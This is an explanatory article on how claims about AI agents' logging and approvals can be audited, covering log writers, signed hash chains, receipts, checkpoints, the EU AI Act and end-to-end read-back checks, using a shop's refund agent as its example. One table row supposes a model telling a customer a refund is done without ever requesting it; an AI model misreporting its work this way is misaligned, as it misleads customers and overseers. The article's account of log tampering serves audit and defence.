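# Evidence Standards for Claims about AI Agent Governance

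## What is being claimed, and who writes the records?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services. Claims about an agent usually come from its operator, the organisation that deploys and runs it, and appear in system documentation, answers to buyers' questionnaires and incident reports. For example, an operator may say that a person approves every payment, or that an evaluation shows the agent is safe to deploy. Evidence standards for such claims cover the records that could support or refute them, the people and programs that write those records, and the questions that remain open even when every record is available. The subject draws on financial auditing, computer security and, in Europe, the law on high-risk AI systems.

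Operators commonly claim that "every action our agent takes is logged". This is too vague to check, and more records would not help. The operator would first have to specify the period, since an agent that logged everything in June may have run for a week in July with logging switched off. The operator would also have to define whether an action includes a database look-up or a payment that the bank refused, and whether an entry can be as brief as "payment made, 14:02" or must give the payee and amount. The claim also needs to identify the log and who wrote it. Finally, "is logged" could mean that every action was recorded or that the records still exist, so if the file was lost in a storage migration, the claim would be true only in the first sense.

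### One tool call and its possible writers

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints, and a customer asks it for a forty-euro refund. The harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. It sends the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools to the company that hosts the model. At this point the harness could record what it sent, and the host could record what it received.

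The model replies with text that includes a structured request to call a refund tool with a certain order number and amount. No money has moved yet. The host could record the reply when sending it, and the harness could record it when receiving it.

The harness must now determine whether to carry out the request. It may show a shop employee a button, and the agent's own interface records a click as a confirmation. Or it may have to obtain a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and records. The two can look alike to the employee, but only the grant leaves a record that the harness did not write.

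If the answer is yes, the harness sends the refund request to a payment service, perhaps through a gateway, a relay run by another team that handles all the agent's outgoing traffic. The gateway could log the request. The payment service could log its arrival and enter the refund in its own ledger. The harness then notes the result from the service's reply, and the operator will probably produce that note if anyone asks. The effect is the change outside the agent, in this case a forty-euro increase in the customer's balance, which may or may not happen. The payment service and the customer's bank hold the records closest to that effect.

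The writer of a record is the party or program that produced it and could have written it differently. The records of one small refund have at least six possible writers, and the shop controls the harness and quite likely the gateway. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, includes the writer in the definition of a checkable claim because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao also points out that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. A second record, meaning an account of the same events by a writer the first does not control, exists only if somebody arranged for one or an outside service keeps one for its own reasons, as payment services do.

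An agent's providers are the outside companies it depends on. The model provider receives the prompts and returns the model's requests, but cannot see whether the harness obeyed them. The identity provider knows which permissions it issued, but what the agent then did may differ from what was permitted. The provider of the service acted on, here the payment company, sees the request but may not know whether it came from an agent or an employee on the same account. Some companies are working on this last problem. A report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that the receiving service can verify where they came from (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

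Some documents about an agent record no events. The shop's configuration, for example, may list a refund tool with no upper limit and an approval step switched on. An auditor can learn from it what the agent could do, but not whether the agent refunded anything in November or whether anyone approved it. Answering those questions requires a run record, which is itself only its writer's account of what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same limit applies over time. Before deployment, an inspector can read code and settings but cannot observe behaviour. Afterwards, an investigator can gather whatever evidence survives but cannot recreate what nobody captured.

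To check that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao proposes recording identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each versioned control, such as the approval step, in the run record and comparing them with the versions in force. Current guidance on this is limited. The draft documentation templates that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in July 2026 cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work, so they have no separate field for an approval step.

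### Four elements and three verdicts

A claim about an agent is auditable, on Zhao's definition, when four things are specified:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, obtainable from named writers
- the decision rule, which fixes what findings lead to what verdict

All four have to be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone has opened a file.

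The shop might restate its claim to say that every refund the complaints agent made through the payment service from 1 to 30 November 2026 has an entry in the harness log with the order number, the amount and the service's transaction number, as version 2 of the shop's logging policy requires. The shop supplies the harness log, and the payment service supplies a list of the refunds made with the agent's credentials. Under the decision rule, the auditor matches the two records by transaction number, which appears in both. The auditor checks the service's list against the log to find refunds that went unlogged, and the log against the list to find entries for refunds that never took place.

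This claim is far narrower than the shop's original one. It leaves out look-ups, drafts and emails, and eleven months of the year. An operator could abuse this by testing a narrow claim but advertising a broader one. Zhao advises operators to write each public claim in this form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet beside it, so that readers can at least see how much of the slogan anyone checked. Vagueness is a worse problem than narrowness, because a vague claim can be defended whatever the records contain.

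A claim that every action in scope met a stated policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one authenticated action in scope violated the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

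The first two verdicts require very different amounts of evidence. One unlogged refund contradicts the November claim, but a thousand matched refunds do not establish it unless something besides the log rules out an unlogged one, because a log cannot show its own completeness. When the violation is an absence, such as a missing log entry, contradicting the claim also requires a complete record for the period. An auditor who finds a transaction with no matching entry therefore has to make sure that the shop handed over its whole November log, since the entry may be missing only from the auditor's copy.

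Nian and colleagues give a short proposition that explains why undecidable verdicts arise more easily than one might expect. Let a policy π need a set of fields F<sub>π</sub>, and let L be the log. If some field in F<sub>π</sub> appears in none of the recorded steps that could help decide π, then π(L) = ⊥, their symbol for undecidable. Suppose the shop requires prior approval for refunds above a hundred euros and its log format has no field for approvals. Every large refund is then undecidable, however many entries are added in the same format. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it is useful because an operator can apply it before the agent has run, by comparing the policy's fields with the log's format.

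This method does not cover some policies. Whether an agent "discloses no identifying information" depends on what its messages mean, which no list of fields can determine. Zhao sets such policies aside and also says that nobody has yet tested the method. The paper's worked example, about an agent that emails documents, uses records constructed for teaching. A proper test would plant known violations among complete records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable". Until someone runs such a test, the case for the definition rests on argument and its origins in audit practice.

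### The debt to financial auditing

Zhao adapts two standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board fairly directly. The first, ISAE 3000, governs assurance engagements on matters other than past financial accounts. In these engagements, a practitioner checks a statement against criteria. Before taking the job, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence needed for a conclusion is obtainable. In Zhao's version, the policy and its version are the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The requirement to settle the decision rule with the operator before looking at any records also comes from ISAE 3000.

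ISA 315, a standard on identifying the risks of misstatement in a set of accounts, distinguishes occurrence from completeness. Occurrence means that recorded events really happened, and completeness means that every relevant event is on record. An invented sale in a ledger violates occurrence, while a missing sale violates completeness. To test occurrence, an auditor might start from a ledger entry and look for the delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the books, for example with a customer's confirmation, and looks for the sale in the ledger, because studying the ledger alone won't reveal a sale that nobody entered.

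The completeness test can be harder to apply to agents than to financial accounts. A merchant's customers and suppliers keep their own books, so an auditor can usually start from those outside records. When an agent renames a file on its operator's server, there is no counterparty to record the change, so an auditor has no outside record to start from unless the operator has arranged for one.

Zhao borrows the structure but leaves out materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), sampling, and the independence of the auditor, so the verdicts are not assurance opinions. The lack of a materiality threshold will probably affect operators most. An accountant would hardly worry about one forty-euro refund without an entry among a hundred thousand, yet it contradicts a claim that "every" refund has one. An operator who finds this harsh can claim less, for instance that at least 99.9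 per cent of refunds have an entry, but would then need a different decision rule, because the three verdicts as defined apply to claims about all actions in scope.

Nian and colleagues start with the system and ask what must be true of an agent and its records before an audit can produce a defensible verdict on one action. They name five dimensions and say that each is necessary. Yue Zhao is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

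| Dimension | The auditor's question | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call without the query |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked first attempt and the retry that followed |
| Policy checkability | Can one decide whether the action complied? | The log format has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call and omits the agent that delegated the task |
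| Evidence integrity | Can one trust the record? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

Integrity, the last row, means that entries have not changed since they were written. Nian and colleagues grade it in four steps, from lowest to highest: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. A signed log has a digital signature that lets a third party verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. A buyer who hears that a product's audit trail is signed has learnt about only one of the table's five dimensions. The log can still fail the other four. For example, a signed refund entry may omit the amount.

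Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. In their own runtime tests, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay does not seem to be the obstacle to wider adoption.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to log. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one. The shop is a deployer, and it is also a provider in the Act's sense if it built the agent itself.

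Under Article 12, every high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after the system has reached the market, and letting deployers monitor its operation. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the automatically generated logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. The minimum period is generally six months under both articles. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide for operators, gives the same figure for Article 19.

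None of these obligations apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the whole block of high-risk obligations that includes Articles 12, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Many agents will never be covered. A refund agent, for example, does not appear to match any use listed in Annex III. But if the European Commission's draft guidelines are adopted as they stand, operators will not be able to avoid the obligations by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats linked agentic systems that serve a high-risk purpose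 as a single system.

The Act mostly leaves open what the logs should contain. appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and ties the logging to the purposes in Article 12.

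In December 2026, neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 had a confirmed legal status under the Act. Their last documented status dates from late September, when Zhao recorded the first as a final draft and the second as "under approval". A standard gains legal weight under the Act when it is referenced in the EU's Official Journal, after which companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first such reference went to EN 18286, on quality management. The logging standard may still arrive quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that AI standards may skip the formal vote after a positive consultation. Comments received would then wait for the next version, so even a correct objection to the logging draft could come too late to change the first edition.

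Under the May 2026 consultation draft, which appears in part in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, companies decide what to log based on the hazards they have identified. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, they must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Traceability under Article 12 means that an authority, or the company that supplied the system, can reconstruct from the system's logs whether it stayed within its intended purpose. The draft's test of traceability therefore relies on records the system produces about itself. The draft also adopts a definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which merges two properties that Zhao carefully separates. A company could truthfully report "log integrity" in the narrow sense, and a reader with the draft standard in mind would take it to mean that nothing is missing.

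Guidance outside Europe is similar. Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. They advise developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever runs the orchestration layer to keep the trails of several agents coherent. These assignments are sensible, but they all fall to parties whose conduct an auditor might be examining.

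Article 12 of the Act covers the recording of events, but it doesn't say who must write or verify the records, or require that an outsider be able to verify them. Some readers still find that stricter duty in the Act. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, argues that the records matter only when an outsider uses them in a dispute, and that the Act therefore requires records a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. The post is right about disputes, but its author makes signed receipts for agent actions and has an interest in this reading of the Act.

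Even if the Act applied to the shop's agent, the shop could meet its logging duties in full and the November claim would still be undecidable. The harness records events automatically, the log serves the listed purposes, and the shop keeps it for six months. But these duties do not oblige the payment service to give an auditor its list of refunds, and the harness log alone cannot show whether the agent made a refund that the log omits. To close this gap, Zhao wants standard setters to ask each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Until they do, buyers will have to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain it.

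## What does a signed log prove?

When a buyer asks who writes an agent's log, the answer may be that it hardly matters because the log is signed. Three refunds by the shop's agent are enough to test that answer. Entry e1 records €40 on order 1001, e2 records €400 on order 1002, and e3 records €25 on order 1003.

A cryptographic hash function H turns any sequence of bytes into a short fingerprint (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same bytes always produce the same fingerprint, changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. An auditor who recorded the fingerprint of e2 on Monday can therefore tell on Friday whether the entry has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so if the fingerprint is stored in the same file as the entry, whoever edits the entry can replace the fingerprint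 too.

A hash also depends on the exact bytes, not their meaning. If one program writes an amount as 400 and another writes it as 400.0, the hashes differ, so an entry can appear altered when nobody has tampered with it. Logging formats avoid this with a canonical form, which fixes the order of fields and the way values are written before anyone computes a hash.

A digital signature adds the missing secret, a private key that the signer keeps while publishing a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over particular bytes, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits them. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key. If the harness signs each entry separately, an intruder can no longer change €400 to €40 in e2 without detection. But the intruder could still remove e2 or swap it with e3, and every remaining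 signature would pass.

### A chain of three refunds

As a hash chain, the three refunds have these fingerprints:

- h1 = H(e1)
- h2 = H(h1, e2)
- h3 = H(h2, e3)

The harness signs h3, the head of the chain. Since h3 depends on h2, and h2 on h1, this one signature covers all three refunds and their order.

Suppose an outsider can write to the file but does not have the key, and changes e2 to €40. When the auditor recomputes the chain, h1 is the same, but h2 and therefore h3 are different, so the signature does not match. The outsider can also recompute the hashes but cannot sign the new h3.

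The key holder can change past entries. If the shop wants e2 to read €40, it changes the entry, computes new values for h2 and h3, and signs the new head. The auditor's check still passes, as it would if the shop had invented all three refunds. The new log contains no trace of the change, so only an old head or old entries held by someone else can show that a different version existed.

Someone may be able to delete the last entry without the signing key. Before e3 was added, h2 was the head, and a harness that signs each new head will have signed it. Anyone who deletes e3 and still has that older signature can present e1 and e2 as the whole log. The chain does expose the removal of e2 from the middle, because it would break at e3. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a proposed format for agent records, Farley (2026) warns against assuming that a chain exposes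 every removal and adds that the record an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest.

Finally, the shop can keep two logs, one with e2 at €400 and one with e2 at €40, and give each to a different auditor. This is called equivocation, or a fork. Each log is properly chained and signed, so neither auditor sees anything wrong. If the auditors compared the signed heads, they would have strong evidence against the shop, but they would first have to know about each other.

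In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tried such attacks on a prototype logger for agents. They attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. A plain hash chain detected all ten reorderings, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion at the final event. It detected none of the forks. These results overstate the protection a plain chain gives. The edits were detected because the next entry still held the old hash, so the simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection at every position, since the plain chain had no signature.

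### Merkle trees

To confirm that one refund belongs to a long chain, an auditor has to go through every later entry up to the head. With a million refunds this is slow, and it may reveal a lot about customers who aren't involved in the dispute. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

For four entries, the logger hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then hashes them in pairs to get H(a, b) and H(c, d). It hashes those two values to get the root R, which it signs. To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor that entry, d and H(a, b). The auditor computes c from the entry, then H(c, d), then R, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof contains two hashes for four entries, three for eight, and log₂ N for N entries when N is a power of two. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, this inclusion proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

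An auditor who saw an earlier root will also want to check that the current tree still contains everything in the earlier one. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) designed a tree-based log that can prove this, again with proofs that grow only logarithmically. They assumed an untrusted logger and auditors who remember earlier roots and challenge the logger to prove that earlier entries haven't changed. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, applied Merkle trees to the certificates that authenticate websites. These certificates go into public logs, where website owners can look for any issued for their sites without their consent. A bad certificate can still enter the log, but it is then hard to keep secret.

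In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, sealing every 100 events in a Merkle tree exposed the changes to the final event that the chain had missed. This works only if the attacker cannot replace the sealed hashes. If the root is stored on the same server as the log, someone who controls the server and the key can rebuild the tree as easily as the chain.

### Timestamps and checkpoints

To get an outside timestamp, the shop sends h3, without the entries, to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs both. If the resulting token reads 17:00 on Friday, the three entries existed by then. The token does not prove that the refunds took place that day, because the shop may have written up Monday's refund on Friday afternoon or made one up. An entry's own time field does not prove when a refund took place either. Sahu (2026), who proposes another record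 format in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, treats that field as the signer's assertion and warns against relying on it where an adversary controls the machine.

An unpredictable value can also show that a record is no older than a certain time. If e3 contains the result of Thursday's public lottery draw, which nobody could have predicted, the shop must have written e3 after the draw. But both limits apply to when the shop wrote the record and do not establish when the refund happened.

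Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta (1991) worked out how to timestamp digital documents when the timestamping service might cheat. In one of their schemes, the service links each certificate to the ones before it, so a backdated certificate would have to fit into a sequence that customers already hold. In the other, the document's hash determines which people must sign the date, so the author cannot pick friendly witnesses. Tamper-evident logs still rely mainly on hash chains and independent witnesses.

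A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the log's current state, such as h3 and the number of entries, stored with a party that the log's writer does not control. A timestamp token can serve as one, but if the shop keeps the only copy, it can delete the token along with e3. Farley writes that such a commitment is "only worth as much as its location". Suppose the shop has given an outside party h3 and the entry count, three. The table covers the attacks that the signed chain alone did not expose.

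| Attack | One outside checkpoint | Several independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The key holder rewrites e2 and re-signs | Exposed: the new head differs from the lodged one | Exposed, even if one witness loses or alters its copy |
| Someone cuts off e3 | Exposed: the log has two entries and the checkpoint covers three | Exposed, even if one witness loses or alters its copy |
| Two auditors receive different logs | Exposed if both auditors consult the same checkpoint | Exposed if the witnesses compare heads, or if auditors demand enough witness signatures |

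Auditors can calculate how many signatures to require. Suppose there are n witnesses, each of whom promises to sign a new head only if it extends the last one they signed, and auditors accept a head with at least q signatures. To pass off two conflicting heads, the shop needs q signatures on each, so at least 2q − n witnesses must break their promise by signing both. With five witnesses, one dishonest or hacked witness may be enough if the threshold is three, but the shop needs at least three such witnesses if the threshold is four.

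A checkpoint protects only what came before it. If the shop lodges h2 and then writes e3, it can still alter or drop e3 until it lodges the next head. When a log and a checkpoint disagree, the auditor may not be able to tell why, because a cut, a fork and a signer's mistake can look the same. For this reason, the format defined in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) now reports only a conflict, whereas an earlier version labelled every such mismatch as truncation. A log that has only grown since the checkpoint does not conflict with it, as long as the lodged head still appears at its proper place.

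Where and how often to lodge checkpoints depends partly on cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare timestamp authorities, transparency logs (public append-only logs like those of Certificate Transparency) and public blockchains. The first two are cheap and simple, but they require the disputing parties to have agreed on an authority or a log beforehand. The paper recommends a blockchain for organisations with no such agreement. It estimates that checkpoints for 100,000 events, one per 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of the log would be unprotected at any time. The cost estimates multiply measured computation by assumed fees, and the experiments did not include the cheaper alternatives.

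The blockchain route also needs some prior agreement, because an auditor has to learn from somewhere else which blockchain contract belongs to the shop. If the shop could name different contracts to different auditors, the auditors would face the same fork problem.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999) protected old log entries by changing the key after each entry. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere and uses the current key to authenticate each entry. It then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in just before entry 500 finds the key for that entry but cannot reverse the hash to get the key for entry 499, and so cannot forge earlier entries. The intruder can still write anything from entry 500 onwards. The method also depends on the machine erasing its keys, since an operator who kept the starting key could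 rewrite the whole log. An auditor therefore gets less protection against tampering by the operator than against tampering by intruders.

### Receipts for agent actions

In 2026, several developers proposed applying these methods to agents. Their formats define receipts, small signed records of single actions or decisions that a third party can check without contacting the issuer. Sahu, Farley and Toraman specify such formats, as does *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026).

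All four proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. None of the four is a standard. A draft expires within six months unless its author replaces it, and each carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress". The table gives the latest versions as of September 2026.

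| Draft | Version and expiry | Main fields | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | 00, 17 February 2027 | Kind of action, details, success or failure, time, optional agent and user | An enforcement program running beside the agent |
| Farley | 03, 2 March 2027 | Tool, decision (such as allow or deny), time, optional fingerprint of the policy | The issuer of the decision, typically a relay between agent and tools |
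| Msebenzi | 00, 29 January 2027 | Tool, hashes of the arguments and the result, decision | The operator |
| Toraman | 01, 16 February 2027 | Action, risk class, verdict, hash of the parameters, optional name of an approver | The producer of the record, with a key tied to the agent |

In each format, a receipt can include the hash of the previous one, so the receipts form a chain. If the shop adopted any of these formats, it would probably run the signing program itself. In Emirdag's (2026) draft, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, the operator still signs the records, but an independent custodian keeps the log. This makes the records harder to rewrite later, though the operator still decides what goes into each one. The draft had an expiry date of 15 October 2026.

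Receipts also tend to omit details an auditor may need. Sahu, Farley and Toraman all tell developers to leave out sensitive content and, where they need to refer to it, to include a hash. A hash of the refund request can confirm the amount only if someone kept the request. If nobody did, a claim about refund amounts is undecidable, however many valid receipts the shop produces. An auditor also cannot rely on comparing the shop's hashes with the payment service's, because Toraman lets each producer choose how to hash the parameters, so two programs may derive different values from the same refund.

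Farley offers an optional way to reveal part of a receipt. The issuer adds a random value to each field, hashes the fields into a small Merkle tree and signs the root. It can then disclose one field with an inclusion proof and withhold the rest. Without the random values, anyone could guess a short field, such as an amount, by hashing every likely value.

A signed receipt can contain unsigned parts. In Sahu's format, developers can add fields that the receipt's own signature does not cover. The next receipt protects those fields because it includes a hash of the entire preceding line, but extra fields on the last receipt have no protection. Toraman avoids this problem by requiring verifiers to reject any receipt with an unknown field.

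The authors are mostly frank about what receipts cannot show. Sahu writes that someone with the key can sign events that never happened, that unrecorded actions leave no trace, and that anyone can cut off the end of a log unnoticed unless there is a commitment outside it. Msebenzi says that a receipt does not identify the model that acted, and that a verifier can detect later alteration but not dishonesty at the time of signing. Toraman explicitly makes no claim that the recorded inputs were true or complete. Farley notes that an "allow" receipt does not show that the tool ran. These statements carry some weight because the authors all have software that implements their formats, so admitting the limits goes against their commercial interest.

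The drafts differ on whether to require outside checkpoints. Sahu deliberately requires none, because the format is meant for machines that may have no network connection. Gomes Marques, in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, builds on Farley's format and requires at least one outside timestamp. A vendor could therefore fully comply with one of these formats and have no protection against its own key holder rewriting the log. Buyers should ask where the vendor sends checkpoints and how often.

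Sources also disagree about what a transparency log achieves. The log accepts a signed statement and returns a receipt proving that it registered the statement. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft that expires on 19 November, say that no auditor with read access can then be shown an inconsistent history. Toraman's June version also presented registration as a remedy for forks. The August version withdraws this claim for anyone who checks receipts offline, because the log might show different histories to different people. Detecting that requires proofs that successive states of the log are consistent, and someone to check them. Toraman's later position is better because a log operator can also equivocate, so the number and independence of witnesses matter.

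### What a valid signature establishes

If a signature verifies against a public key, and nobody has broken the signature method, then a holder of the matching private key signed the bytes it covers. The holder may be the harness, an administrator with access to the server, or a thief. The log format determines which bytes are signed, and these may be fewer than the reader sees on the screen. Any conclusion about identity, honesty or authority needs a further premise.

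A signature identifies the shop only if the key belonged to the shop and nobody else could use it when the signature was made. The evidence for this has to come from outside the log, for example from a contract that names the public key. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign an invented log and include the public key in the file, and every signature will then match. Farley considers a check against such an embedded key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance. The format has prohibited such checks since a public test of an earlier version revealed the gap. The agent's name needs separate evidence. In Toraman's format, the name is only a label until the verifier has a list of the keys that each agent may use.

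Treating a signed entry as honest means assuming that the signer knew what happened and recorded it truthfully. A second signature helps only if it comes from someone else. Under Farley's rules, supporting evidence counts as independent when another party has signed it and the verifier knows, from a source other than the receipt, that the receipt signer does not control that party's key. Otherwise, an operator could confirm its own statement with a spare key. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest remote attestation, in which a machine supplies verifiable evidence about the software it is running. This could support the claim that an unmodified harness wrote the entry, but an unmodified harness will also record false information that it receives.

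The €400 refund was authorized only if someone with the power to approve it did so before the agent made it. Toraman's format has a field for the approver's name, but the check does not connect that name to a key, so a receipt passes even if the person it names has never held one. If the refund's receipt merely lists the manager as approver, its signature shows only that whoever held the harness's key signed a record containing the manager's name. Better evidence would be an approval of this refund signed with a key already registered to the manager, though even that would not show that the manager held the device or read the request.

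## Why does a genuine log entry not prove that the action took effect?

Suppose the manager did approve the €400 refund on order 1002, and the harness signed entry e2 with a key that nobody else could use. The customer may still be waiting for the money. The argument has two premises:

1. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed a particular statement.
2. A statement can be false at the moment its writer signs it.

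A log entry that reads "refunded €400" can have a valid signature even if no refund was made. Checking the signature does not involve checking the customer's bank balance, so the result is the same whether or not the money arrived.

A genuine log entry can be false without anyone lying. A harness may write "refund made" as soon as the payment service responds to its request. If 2 per cent of refunds fail after that response, 20 out of 1,000 entries record refunds that customers never received, even though all 1,000 signatures are valid. Each entry is still evidence that a refund very likely happened, but the auditor has to learn the failure rate from somewhere other than the log.

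In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes that operators state the mechanism behind every evidence claim, the assumptions it needs, and a limitation. For e2, the claim would be that the harness recorded a refund, and the limitation would be that the entry does not show whether the customer received the money. Brömme offers this as a vocabulary and has not tested it on a working system.

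Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a record, just because it exists, answers whatever question people have. For example, a firewall may log which tool calls it let through. If a permitted call destroyed data, readers tend to assume that the log covers the destruction, although the firewall recorded only what crossed the boundary and nothing about the target system. Solozobov seems right that the mistake is so tempting because the question a record leaves open is usually closely related to one it answers well.

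### Six stages of a refund and an email

A refund can fail at several points between the model's request and the customer's bank balance. The table shows these points and, for comparison, those for an email that the agent sends through the shop's mail provider. Each failure can happen even if every earlier stage succeeded.

| Stage | Record that would show it | How a refund can fail here | How an email can fail here |
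|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks | The model's reply, including the tool request | The model tells the customer that the refund is done but never requests it | The model drafts the message but never requests the sending tool |
| The harness sends | The gateway's log of outgoing requests | The approval step blocks the request | The harness rejects a malformed address |
| The service accepts | The service's reply and its own request log | The shop's credentials have expired | The attachment is too large |
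| The service commits | For the refund, the service's ledger; for the email, the receiving mail server's log | The service writes the refund, then rolls it back when a later step fails | The receiving server turns the message away |
| The change persists | The same ledger or mailbox at a later date | The service reverses the refund because the shop's account cannot cover it | A security filter removes the message an hour later |
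| The recipient is affected | The customer's bank statement, or a reply to the email | The bank holds the money for a fraud check | Nobody opens the message |

Harness logs may most often be wrong about the step from acceptance to commitment, where a careless programmer can most easily make a mistake. HTTP, the protocol most web services use, has a response code, 202, for a request that the server has accepted but not finished processing and may never carry out. The code belongs to the same family as 200, the ordinary code for success, so a harness that treats the whole family alike will record a queued refund as completed.

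An email can also fail to arrive after a mail server accepts it. The server is responsible for delivering the message or reporting the failure, but the report arrives later as a separate message, quite possibly in a mailbox that neither the agent nor any employee reads. If the agent buys something by card, the bank's authorisation only reserves the money. The reservation lapses if the seller never collects the money, so the log can show an authorised payment that never settled.

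The log can also record a failure when the action succeeded. If the payment service makes the refund but its reply gets lost, the harness records a timeout. An agent that tries again may refund the customer twice, while the log shows one failure and one success. Payment services commonly let the shop attach a unique identifier to each request, so they can recognise the second attempt as a repeat.

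### Why the check belongs at the endpoint

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark (1984) explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* why careful work at the intermediate stages cannot replace a check at the end. Their main example is sending a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose or change data, and either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. They therefore proposed that the receiving computer read the stored copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short value that depends on the file's contents) and return it to the sender. The sender compares it with the original's checksum and resends the file if they differ.

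"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked every packet on each link between machines. Programmers who used the network assumed that their files were safe. But one gateway machine had a memory fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. The link checks had worked correctly, but they did not cover data in the gateway's memory.

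The paper also discusses acknowledgements, which are closer to the refund example. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement when it had delivered a message to the destination computer. This was less useful to applications than the network's designers had expected, because applications needed to know whether the program at the other end had acted on the message, and only that program could confirm that. Similarly, the shop's gateway log shows that the refund request went out, but not that the refund took effect.

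Saltzer, Reed and Clark accepted that intermediate checks can be worthwhile because an early retry takes less time than repeating the whole transfer. Similarly, when a refund goes missing, signed logs from the harness and gateway help the shop find the stage where it stopped.

The endpoint that matters depends on the claim. The November claim concerns refunds made through the payment service, so the auditor should check that service's ledger. If the shop advertises that every customer got their money back within a week, the auditor needs evidence from the customers or their banks. An operator can therefore save a lot of work by claiming only what an auditor can confirm at an accessible endpoint.

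### Reading the result back

The simplest check is a read-back. After the agent requests the refund, a separate program looks up the transaction number at the payment service and compares the amount and status with the log entry. The program should have its own read-only account and run outside the harness. If a bug in the harness turned "pending" into "made", it will probably do so again when the same code performs the check. The program should also query the live ledger, because a cached copy can show a refund that the service has since rolled back.

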